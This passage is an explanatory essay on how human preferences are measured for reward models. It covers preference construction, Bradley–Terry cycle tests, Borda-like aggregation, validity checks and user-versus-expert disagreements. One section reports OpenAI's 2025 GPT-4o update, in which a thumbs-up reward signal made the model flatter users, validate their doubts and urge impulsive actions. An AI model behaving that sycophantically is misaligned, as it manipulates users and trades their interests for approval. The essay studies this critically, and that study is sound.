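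| What the researchers changed | Points so far: without → with | Closeness to best play: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Trained people in the rule | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Trained them, then switched to a new game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changed the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In the last row, the ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people towards counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made almost no difference, perhaps because people were already judging the paths that way. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to push people towards a third rule significantly increased their agreement with a different rule.

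Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then fitted a reward function to each group's choices and tested how well a simulated driver performed with it. In most comparisons, influencing people made near-perfect driving more common, though the researchers judged this from graphs, not a statistical test. Training people to count points made the learned reward worse in the original game, which the researchers attribute to a technical difficulty in recovering rewards under that rule.

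Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment that displayed the numbers. In the first question experiment, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. Unlike the participants, a rater comparing Ruth's drafts has no list of points to learn first.

Still, the design separates people's values from the question they are answering, which ordinary ratings don't do. Everyone had learned the same values, yet changing the question changed their choices. So a rater whose answers shift with the wording may have a stable view and be answering two different questions about it. Also, if a rule predicts choices better after training, that doesn't show that people thought that way before. Those trained to count points followed that rule, but rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3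 for those trained in the other rule.

### Preferring something three times in four

A person can have a stable preference even if her choices vary. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value for a person, plus a random amount that differs from one occasion to the next, and she picks the option with the higher total. The Bradley–Terry model is one example. If Ruth would choose the firm draft over the gentle one on 75% of occasions, its fixed value in this model is 1.1 higher, because σ(1.1) is about 0.75. She might choose differently on Tuesday and Thursday while the 75% rate stays the same for years. On this view, the rate is the stable fact about her, and any single choice is noisy evidence of it.

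Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences and think training on such a rate can be reasonable. But they object that the rate doesn't show what produced it. Suppose a rater always picks the firm draft when it comes first and picks it half the time when it comes second. The rate is 75% if the order is random and 100% if the firm draft always comes first. The extra 25 points come from the page layout. Likewise, a rater who thinks two drafts are equally good and a rater who has no opinion can both choose each draft half the time.

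A developer can detect order effects by varying the order, and can add a term for them to the model. So random utility is a good reply to anyone who infers from a changed answer that the person had no preference. But the 75% is a stable fact about Ruth only if it stays near 75% when the developer changes something that shouldn't matter to her.

### Can experience reveal a preference?

The economist Charles Plott is more optimistic. He and David Grether suspected that poor experimental methods caused the preference reversals, so they repeated the bets with real money and controls for many other explanations. In 1979 they reported that the reversals persisted. Plott later proposed the "discovered preference hypothesis", according to which people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before their choices show them. In his view, first attempts are often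 impulsive, so most of the experiments test people too early.

Some evidence supports this. In 1996, James Cox and Grether reported that the usual reversals appeared when people first bid for the bets in an auction, but had largely gone by the fifth round. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden later suggested that such findings could instead arise because people's bids drift towards the prices they have just seen. If so, the market partly creates people's preferences instead of just revealing them.

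People can be consistent about something arbitrary, so consistency doesn't show that they had stable preferences before they were asked. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) had students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would pay that price for various goods, such as wine and a computer keyboard, and then gave the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the upper half offered between 57% and 107% more, depending on the item. Yet nearly all the students ranked two wines sensibly, offering more for the better one.

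Plott would expect poor first attempts from raters because of the conditions they work under. The person who picked the firm draft, for example, never learns whether Ruth's brother replied. A mediator who has watched hundreds of families argue has had at least some feedback, and someone who has cooked a recipe five times has had plenty. If Plott is right, ratings from people with this kind of experience should vary less with wording and order than ratings from people who have never seen the results of an answer.

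### Which preferences were already there?

The classic experiments focus on choices between options of similar value. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the average values of their bets, and both of Tversky and Kahneman's programmes would save 200 people on average. Nobody would need to construct a preference between a 99% chance of $4 and a 99% chance of $16. Similarly, almost any rater who knows the law will prefer the right court deadline to the wrong one, regardless of the order of the answers or the wording of the question. People seem to discover such preferences rather than construct them, because the reason for the preference existed before anyone asked. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect stable preferences where one answer is clearly better.

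Someone with a settled view may also choose differently when circumstances change. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that one person will want different behaviour from a chatbot in different settings. Violence might suit a fantasy game, but nobody would want it in a kindergarten. Ruth could prefer the firm draft in March and the gentle one in April because her brother lost his job in between. To test whether her preferences are stable, researchers have to keep such facts the same.

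People seem to form judgements on the spot when they weigh unlike things against each other and neither is obviously better, such as tact against frankness, or money against phone calls. These judgements may be a small share of all ratings, but they include many of the disputed cases in which developers most want to know what people value.

Developers could check much of this cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, in separate sessions if possible and otherwise with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 rating job. If a rater's answers to the repeated items vary without a pattern, that would suggest there is little preference to measure. If the answers change with the order or the wording, that would suggest the rater is forming them from those cues. Steady answers are better evidence of a preference, provided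 they stay the same when the developer varies features such as length. None of these checks can detect whether raters consistently interpret "helpful" differently from one another.

Convergence from different starting points would be more convincing. Suppose researchers ask one group of people who have lent money to relatives about the money first, and another group about the relationship first. The first group will probably give the money more weight at the start. The researchers then follow both groups through several real disputes and ask again. If the groups end up with similar weights without seeing each other's answers, there was probably a preference for them to discover. If each group settles near where it began, the first question helped create the preference, however firmly people now hold it. Ruth's case gives little reason for confidence, since few people lend money to a brother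 often enough to learn from it. She probably knew from the start that she wanted both the money and the phone calls, but not that 56 to 44 was the right way to divide the points.

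## Do people's choices fit a single scale of reward?

Stable choices don't always fit on a single scale. Ruth might pick the firm draft over the gentle one, the gentle one over the joke, and the joke over the firm one, every time she was asked. No scores could describe these choices, because the firm draft would have to score both higher and lower than the joke. Measurement theorists have worked out which patterns of comparisons can be described by numbers, and how much those numbers mean.

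### When numbers can stand for comparisons

According to the representational theory of measurement, numbers measure an attribute if relations among the numbers mirror relations among the objects. People can find that one rod is longer than another, or that a customer prefers one cake to another, before assigning any numbers. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe two problems in assigning them. One is to show that suitable numbers exist, which they do only if the comparisons meet certain conditions, called axioms. The other is to work out how far someone could change the numbers and still describe the same comparisons.

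Vessonen's *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement* gives the example of Maya, who prefers lemon cake to strawberry and strawberry to chocolate. Numbers can represent her preferences if two axioms hold: she can compare any two of the cakes, and her preferences are transitive, so she also prefers lemon to chocolate. The scale is ordinal, which means that any numbers in the right order will do, whether 3, 2 and 1 or 900, 2 and 1.

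Averages can mislead on an ordinal scale, where grades show only order. Suppose two mediators grade the firm draft 1 and 5, and the gentle draft 3 and 4. The gentle draft has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. But replacing the 5 with a 10 would preserve the order of the grades and give the firm draft the higher average, 5.5 against 3.5.

On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences also have meaning. People can multiply all the numbers by a positive constant and add another constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but any other change would lose information. On a ratio scale, such as length in metres, they can only multiply. An attribute with the structure of a quantity needs at least an interval scale.

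The usual axioms for length rely on laying rods end to end, and there is no equivalent way to join one person's satisfaction to another's. By the 1940s, some physicists and philosophers had concluded that psychologists could never have an adequate basis for measurement. In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed another way to measure, called conjoint measurement, which applies when two attributes jointly produce a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of temperature and pressure, which together determine the volume of a gas.

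Vessonen explains the idea with exams, where the chance of a right answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Suppose Ann is more likely to get question 2 right than Ben is to get question 1 right, so her lead in ability outweighs any extra difficulty. Suppose Ben is also more likely to get question 3 right than Carl is to get question 2 right. Then Ann should be more likely to get question 3 right than Carl is to get question 1 right, because her lead over Carl is her lead over Ben plus Ben's lead over Carl. If real students broke this rule, no scale that simply subtracts difficulty from ability could describe them.

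This axiom, called double cancellation, uses only the order of the probabilities. Yet Luce and Tukey proved that if it and the other axioms hold, ability and difficulty can each be measured on an interval scale. Perfect data from the Rasch model satisfy double cancellation. The Bradley–Terry model has the same form, with a better rival answer in place of a harder question, so perfect data from it satisfy the axiom too.

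### Adding up the odds

There is a simpler test for Bradley–Terry scores. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B equals r(A) − r(B). Going round a loop of three answers gives:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Each score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is zero whatever the scores are. The same is true of longer loops.

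If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If B beats C 70% of the time, the odds are about 2.33. Adding the logarithms of odds is the same as multiplying the odds, so the odds that A beats C must be 3.5, and A must win 3.5/4.5, or 77.8%, of the time.

Suppose raters choose A over C only 65% of the time. The log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A then sum to 0.41 + 0.85 − 0.62, or about 0.63, rather than zero, so no scores fit exactly. The majority preferences are still transitive, because most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. An ordinal scale can therefore describe the majorities, even though the differences don't add up as a quantity requires.

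Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, also proves the converse, that suitable scores exist if the log odds sum to zero around every loop. In the 77.8% case, if C's score is set to 0, B's must be 0.85 and A's must be 1.25, whether the developer calculates A's score directly from C or by way of B. If the sum were not zero, the two calculations would give A different scores.

The developer could have given C any score, because the scale has no natural zero. Any two sets of scores that fit the same choices must have the same difference for every pair that raters compared, so they can differ only by an added constant. Most interval scales also allow the scores to be doubled, but this one doesn't, because under the formula a difference of 1 always means a 73% chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring response.

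The argument works only for answers connected by a chain of comparisons. Raters normally compare answers to the same question, so the scores for each question can all be shifted by their own arbitrary constant. If a soup recipe scores 4 and Ruth's firm draft scores 1.5, it doesn't follow that the recipe is more helpful. The reward model outputs both numbers, but people's choices don't determine how they compare.

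### Easy comparisons and hard ones

Developers usually fit Bradley–Terry scores whether or not the choices pass the cycle test. Xing studies raters who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. Xing assumes that each answer has a "deliberative reward", the value raters would give it if they took everything relevant into account. The log odds of a choice are then η + β × (difference in deliberative reward), where β measures how much attention raters pay to that pair and η covers habits such as favouring whichever answer comes first. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, attention only stretches or shrinks the scale. If β varies, the log odds around a loop of comparisons generally no longer sum to zero.

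Suppose answers A, B and C deserve rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B and C take the same approach, so raters easily see that B is better than C. A takes a different approach, so raters find it hard to compare with B or C. The table shows one version of Xing's example, in which raters see each pair equally often.

| Comparison | Raters' actual choices | Prediction from the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
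| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right on every pair, and A beats both B and C. But the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so an assistant trained on them would learn to prefer B. Hiring more raters wouldn't change this, but if the developer compared B with C only a tenth as often as the other pairs, A would get the highest score.

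Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe fitting as finding the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. They also simulated choices that no scores could fit. With more data, the scores settled but the predictions stayed wrong. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the choices did follow the model.

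We can't tell from choices alone whether attention is the cause. Xing shows that any scores for A, B and C will match the table exactly if raters have suitable habits. Even without such habits, any scores that put the three answers in the right order can still match the table, given suitable levels of attention, so A might deserve a score of 2 or 200.

This matters most when raters split evenly. They may do so because the two drafts are equally good, or because hardly anyone notices that one contains a wrong court deadline. The Bradley–Terry model gives the drafts equal scores in both cases. Collecting more ratings is an inefficient way to find the difference, because when few raters notice the error, halving their share roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed.

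### A small misfit in a large set of votes

Xing applied the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots without knowing which chatbots wrote them. The data cover 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing excluded ties, which made up 31% of the contests, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group of models. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

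The log odds split into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a leftover cyclic part. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the total, measured by squared log odds. Some of that is chance, since votes simulated from a perfect Bradley–Terry model gave 2.5% on average. But only one simulation in 20 exceeded 3.5%, and Xing puts the probability of a result of at least 4.2% under that model at 0.008.

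One score per model doesn't fit the votes exactly, but it comes close. After allowing for chance, Xing estimates that using a single score loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, compared with the 1 bit carried by a fair coin toss. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides also weakens the evidence against a single score, raising the probability to 0.06 on the same pairs.

Inattention is one possible explanation for the leftover part, which was largest for coding questions. Those take effort to judge, but there were too few votes on each subject for a firm conclusion. Another is that the votes combine many people and many questions, so three chatbots with different strengths could form a loop even if every answer to every question had a definite score.

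### Three raters and a loop

Combining people's rankings can produce a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even if each person's ranking is sensible. Suppose three raters rank the drafts from best to worst. The first ranks them firm, gentle, joke; the second gentle, joke, firm; and the third joke, firm, gentle. Two of the three prefer firm to gentle, two prefer gentle to joke, and two prefer joke to firm.

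Each step has odds of 2 to 1, so on a Bradley–Terry scale the firm draft would have to beat the joke with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. It actually wins only a third of the time. The best fit gives all three drafts the same score, although no rater thinks any two are equally good.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) considers a weaker requirement than the Bradley–Terry model's, which is only that one answer score higher than another whenever a majority prefers it. The paper proves that, if there are no tied votes, such scores exist exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. With three answers, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings contain a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100%, provided that raters' rankings are partly random and no answer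 is overwhelmingly more popular than the rest.

Liu and colleagues are right that reward models can't fully capture human preferences, but this may not matter much in practice. Their result needs only one cycle among thousands of answers, and the answers in that cycle may hardly differ. Real raters also agree about many answers, such as those that give the wrong court deadline. There can also be a best answer even when others form a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all.

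### An accidental voting rule

When raters disagree, fitting a reward model combines their preferences much as an election combines votes. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell identified the voting rule for cases with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In these cases, standard fitting ranks answers by their Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

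If raters see every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's total predicted wins against all its rivals equal its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with more actual wins must get the higher score. An answer's average share of wins is its Borda count in different units, so the scores rank answers by Borda count. This explains Xing's example, where B won 64% of its comparisons overall and A won 60%.

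Suppose three of five raters rank the drafts firm, gentle, joke, and the other two gentle, joke, firm. A majority prefers the firm draft to each of the others, but the gentle draft gets 7 Borda points, the firm draft 6 and the joke 2. The fitted scores predict that 58% of raters will choose gentle over firm, but 60% actually choose firm.

This result has some merit, since two raters put the firm draft last and a rule that looks only at majorities ignores that. But without the joke, the firm draft would win by three votes to two. The assistant would learn to write gentle messages because the developer happened to include a joke that none of the majority would want to send. The developer has made a value judgement about whose preferences count, probably without noticing, so Alexandrova's term "inattention" fits well.

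Comparisons of two answers also hide how people disagree. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. In the first case everyone puts B in the middle, and in the second everyone puts A there. A developer looking for a compromise would want to know which answer is in the middle, but can't find out if each rater compares only one pair. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers.

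### Dropping the single score

Some developers avoid these problems by not assigning each answer a single score. The simplest alternative is a model that takes two answers together and predicts which one people will choose. It can learn preferences that form a loop (A over B, B over C, and C over A), but ranking many answers is slow because it has to process every pair.

The General Preference Model is faster. In its simplest version, it gives each answer an arrow instead of a score, and predicts the choice between two answers from the angle between their arrows. If the arrows for the firm, gentle and joke drafts are a third of a turn apart, each draft beats the next one around the circle by the same margin.

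Arrows are a poor way to represent an answer that is better than all the rest. On a flat page, no fourth arrow can beat all three drafts in that loop. Adding dimensions helps, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some loop in which no arrow can beat every answer. They therefore give each answer both an ordinary score and an arrow. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, this improved results by 1.23% for one small language model. So small a gain suggests that a single score already captures most of what the test measures.

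Without a single score, developers need a different goal for training. Nash learning sets two assistants against each other, training each to write answers that people prefer to the other's. The goal is a strategy that no rival can beat more than half the time. For the three raters in the Condorcet cycle, that strategy is to write each draft a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the solution mixes answers exactly when no single answer wins a majority against every other. They see this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. But Ruth gets only one draft, which would be a joke a third of the time, so it would be better to ask her what she wants.

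A general preference model also learns whatever caused the loops in people's choices. If raters failed to notice that the deadline was wrong, the model will very accurately predict that they miss it. Xing points out that describing people's choices is a different task from recovering the difference in value behind them.

### Does disagreement measure distance?

Showing that choices pass the cycle test does not answer Michell's objection that psychologists treat attributes as quantities without checking. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) adds that test developers hardly recognise that the claim that attributes are quantities is a hypothesis, and thinks they should test it with conjoint measurement.

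The assumption goes back at least to 1860, when Gustav Fechner proposed measuring the distance between two sensations by counting the just noticeable differences between them. Luce and Suppes object that Fechner had no evidence that these differences were equal. The Bradley–Terry model similarly assumes that two pairs of answers are equally far apart if raters split 73 to 27 on both.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) reply in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* that Michell's criticism applies to older methods, which treat a test score as a true score plus error, but is largely irrelevant to models such as Rasch's. Those models use probabilities because people make errors, which doesn't show that psychologists have stopped thinking critically. Borsboom and Mellenbergh also argue that researchers can't test in isolation whether an attribute is a quantity. If exam results don't fit the Rasch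 model, the reason might be that ability isn't a quantity, that the exam measures two abilities, or that some students were guessing.

In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell replies that the charge was against psychologists, not their models. He adds that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter takes for granted. A researcher with good evidence that nobody guessed and that the exam measures one ability could learn something about whether that ability is quantitative from the model's bad fit.

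Borsboom and Mellenbergh seem right that data can contradict the Rasch and Bradley–Terry models, as the Chatbot Arena votes did. But Michell's complaint applies better to everyday practice. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the standard approach is to assume that the data follow the Bradley–Terry model and learn the scores without first testing that assumption.

A model can infer distances between answers only because raters disagree and make mistakes. If they didn't, the better answer would win every time, and the choices would show only an order. To turn this variation into distances, the model has to assume a shape for it. The psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed a normal curve in 1927. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70%, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 78.2% of the time, while the Bradley–Terry model predicts 77.8%. It would take a huge number of ratings to detect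 that difference. If both percentages were 95%, C should beat A about once in 360 comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model and about once in 2,000 under Thurstone's. So the two models can fit ordinary choices equally well but disagree about how far apart the best and worst answers are.

How often people confuse two things can also depend on what else they might encounter. Luce and Suppes describe experiments in which people identify a stimulus, such as a sound, from a known set. The estimated spread of people's impressions of each stimulus is about three times as large with seven possible stimuli as with two. If ratings work the same way, the distance between two drafts on the reward scale may partly depend on the batch they came in.

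### A perfect fit to something else

Vessonen counts a good fit to the Rasch model as evidence that an attribute has an interval scale, but only if researchers have other evidence that the test measures the right attribute. Reward modelling is an example of why that condition matters.

Developers can create preference data without raters by taking one answer from a strong language model and, independently, one from a weak model, and always labeling the strong model's answer as the winner. Pukdee and colleagues prove that data made this way fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, even though nobody has judged whether any answer is helpful. An answer's score is the logarithm of how many times as likely the strong model is to write it as the weak model. If the strong model is four times as likely to write an answer, that answer scores 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4.

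Human raters can produce the same kind of result. Suppose the firm draft deserves 2 and the gentle draft 1, but raters like long messages and the gentle draft gains 3 points for its length, so it scores 4 to the firm draft's 2. If each draft's length bonus is fixed and raters give equal attention to every pair, the score differences around every loop still sum to zero. The cycle test therefore can't detect this bias, or any other that works like a second score added to the first.

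### Loops around a real difference

A bad fit is just as hard to interpret. There may be no fact about which answer is better, but choices can also fit badly when there is one. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so there was always a correct answer unless the bars were equally close. The most sensitive participant responded six times as strongly to the same difference as the least sensitive one. If a developer pooled choices from people like these, with different people judging different pairs, the log odds could fail the cycle test even though every angle was a definite quantity.

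The same experiment suggests that response times could help researchers tell whether an even split reflects a close call or hides a difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target, and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Their choices showed which bar was closer but almost nothing about the size of the gap, while their response times carried some information about it. It is unclear whether this would work for long written answers, since a rater may be slow just because there is a lot to read.

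A developer who finds a loop can try to remove its possible causes one at a time. If the loop disappears when raters get more time or can look up the law, inattention probably caused it. If it disappears when the developer looks at each rater's choices separately, the raters ranked the drafts differently, and there may still be a fact about which draft is best for each of them.

The hardest case for a single scale is one well-informed person whose choices form a cycle. Suppose Ruth cares about getting her money back, keeping the peace, and how much she would enjoy sending the message. From best to worst, the drafts rank firm, gentle, joke for getting the money back; gentle, joke, firm for keeping the peace; and joke, firm, gentle for enjoyment. If she compares two drafts at a time and picks the one that does better on two of the three, she will choose firm over gentle, gentle over joke, and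 joke over firm. There is a fact about which draft is best overall only if she cares about some of these things more than others, by amounts definite enough to break the cycle.

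## When two measures of satisfaction disagree, is one of them wrong?

Ruth liked the firm draft when she read it and regretted it a month later. One of those judgements may have been wrong, or the two may have been about different things.

Physicists face the same choice when two instruments disagree. On Earth, a spring scale marked in kilograms agrees with a balance that compares an object with standard weights. On the Moon, the balance gives the same result, but the spring scale reads about a sixth as much. People could say that the spring scale has become inaccurate, or that it measures weight, which depends on gravity, while the balance measures mass.

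Tal's *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012) asks when disagreement among instruments is a sign of error and when it means they measure different quantities. Tal argues that the readings alone can't settle this. Any gap between the results of two procedures could come from a systematic error, which pushes every reading the same way, or from a real difference between two quantities. Agreement doesn't settle it either, because an error might cancel out such a difference.

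General rules for telling quantities apart have the same problem. The philosopher Brian Ellis proposed in 1966 that two procedures measure the same quantity if they always put objects in the same order. Raw readings from real instruments rarely pass that test, so somebody has to correct the errors first. But to know what counts as an error, they must already have decided what both instruments measure.

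Tal's solution is to test models of the instruments, like those physicists use to correct caesium clocks. Heat radiation from a clock's surroundings slightly changes its rate. If clocks in two rooms drift apart, physicists can calculate how much of the gap is due to temperature, then warm one room and see whether the gap changes as predicted. If it does, they have good reason to correct both clocks and keep treating them as measures of one quantity.

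A developer could do something similar with early and late ratings. If anger makes people overrate firm drafts, the gap should be largest for the angriest users and shrink if the developer waits an hour before asking. If both predictions come true, the developer has explained the gap, but can call the early ratings inaccurate only if "satisfaction" means how people feel once they have calmed down. If it means how they feel on reading the answer, their anger is part of what the developer wanted to measure. Physicists had already settled the corresponding question by defining the second for an atom at absolute zero.

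Two measures can also disagree because they measure different things. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, point out that users rate a whole system, including the instructions and tools around the model, while most tests score the model's answers under fixed conditions. They gave three models a prompt telling them to help users check their answers. In blind scoring of 180 transcripts, the prompt raised one model to the top score and made no difference to another. So a model could do better than another in a laboratory test and worse with users without either result being wrong.

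### Evidence that two measures belong together

Psychologists use two kinds of evidence to decide whether measures assess the same attribute. Convergent evidence is a high correlation between measures that should assess the same attribute, and discriminant evidence is a low correlation between measures that should assess different ones. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended collecting both at once by measuring at least two attributes with at least two methods.

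Suppose users and mediators each rate 500 drafts for helpfulness and for politeness. The users' helpfulness ratings correlate at 0.32 with the mediators' helpfulness ratings, but at 0.6 with the users' own politeness ratings. The users may be basing both ratings on one general impression of each draft.

Noise lowers correlations, so 0.32 may understate how closely the mediators and users agree. If the mediators rate the same drafts again and their two sets of ratings correlate 0.81, while the users' two sets correlate 0.49, then two measures of the same thing should correlate only √(0.81 × 0.49), or 0.63. Dividing 0.32 by 0.63 gives about 0.51, which estimates the correlation between the two groups without noise, so they would still disagree a good deal. This correction assumes that the errors are unrelated. If both groups overrate long drafts, the result will be too high.

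A correlation is also unaffected by constant differences. If users scored every draft exactly two points higher than mediators did, the correlation would be perfect, and it wouldn't show which group was too generous.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* describes a stricter proposal that requires consistent results across both environments and instruments. Its proponents call a setup that is consistent only across environments "pre-measurement". Thumbs-ups might be pre-measurement if they were the same on phones and laptops, in the morning and at night, but matched no other measure of helpfulness.

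All these comparisons are hard to interpret if "helpful" means different things to different people. Measurement invariance is psychometricians' term for the requirement that a scale work the same way for everyone. A helpfulness scale meets it if people judging equally helpful answers are equally likely to give each score, whichever group they belong to.

This fails if some raters read "helpful" as informative, others as emotionally supportive and others as actionable, which are readings that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. Suppose three raters agree that a draft deserves 5 out of 5 for information, 2 for support and 4 for giving Ruth something to do. If each rater scores "helpfulness" by a different one of these qualities, the average is 3.7. If a developer then hired more raters who score by support, the average would fall, even though the draft and everyone's opinion of it had stayed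 the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend different remedies for different causes of disagreement. If raters value different things, developers might personalise the assistant. If raters read the question differently, developers should improve the question. A developer could find out which it is by replacing the broad question with three narrower ones. If the disagreement disappears, the raters saw the draft in the same way. But some of them may have read "helpful" as "supportive" because they want support from an assistant. In that case the difference in interpretation is also a difference in values, which a clearer question would hide.

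### Programmers who felt faster

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

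In this case, one measure was clearly wrong, because the programmers were estimating time and METR had recorded it. Even a strict operationalist, who may treat felt speed and recorded speed as two concepts, can accept this, because the programmers were estimating what the record would show. A realist would say that each task took a definite time whatever anyone believed. A constructivist would add that people chose the unit of time and METR chose what counted as finishing a task, but that neither choice makes the programmers' estimates correct.

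Their feeling that the work went quickly may still have been an accurate sign of how little effort it took, even if it was a bad estimate of time. Supervising an AI could take less effort than writing code, but we can't tell from the recorded times whether the work was easier.

The slowdown finding is also out of date. In a follow-up study, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for programmers who returned from the first study and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include increases of up to 9%, but METR concluded that the AI tools of late 2025 probably did speed people up. Some programmers reported very large gains, which METR is reluctant to trust after its first study. Even if every task was timed accurately, the true effect could be much larger than the measured effect, because the programmers and tasks that would have benefited most may have dropped out of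 the experiment.

A feeling of control can sometimes be checked independently too. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that fake controls can make users more satisfied without improving anything, while users may not notice large effects from controls that work. An engineer can check whether moving a slider changes what someone sees. If it doesn't, users are wrong to believe they control their feed, although they really are more satisfied.

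### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a disagreement that no such check could settle. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

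Before the release, OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-ups, choices between answers and usage. These results were good, as were those of most automated tests. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users seemed to like it, and began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started.

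OpenAI calls this "the wrong call" and accepts responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly. That assumes the feedback was evidence of something other than approval. A realist would agree, and would say that users did like the model but OpenAI was wrong to infer that it was more helpful. A strict operationalist can say only that approval and expert impressions are separate properties, and that OpenAI chose approval and later wished it had chosen expert impressions.

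The constructivist has an unusually good case here. Before the trial, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Users' approval was therefore a poor measure of good behaviour by OpenAI's existing standard, and the company didn't have to invent a new definition after the results embarrassed it.

The experts' impressions were a weak standard on their own. "Slightly off" could have meant many things, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI also relied partly on user feedback when it decided in the days after the release that the model was misbehaving. It gives no figures for the trial or the later feedback, so we can't tell how much the two differed, or whether the small group of testers differed from other users. A discriminant test, such as checking whether added flattery raises an answer's share of thumbs-ups,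 could have warned OpenAI earlier.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies usually rank posts by engagement, which includes replies, shares and time spent reading. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this ranking with what users say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it, scoring "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

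Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets, a very small difference. But they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. The political tweets the algorithm chose also contained much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers angrier.

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues infer that it serves the preferences people reveal by their behaviour better than the ones they state, especially in politics. The experiments measured total time on the site and the survey covered individual tweets, so the two results don't measure quite the same thing. People might spend longer on Twitter because of the other tweets the algorithm chooses, while liking and reading its political choices less. To show a direct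 conflict, researchers would need to record what people did with the tweets they rated.

When the two measures conflict, the survey answers may not be the correct one, even though people gave them more thought. Milli and colleagues tested the effect of relying on those answers by building a third timeline for each user from the tweets that user rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's timeline, mostly because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Users had only about 20 tweets to choose from, so a larger selection might have given a different result.

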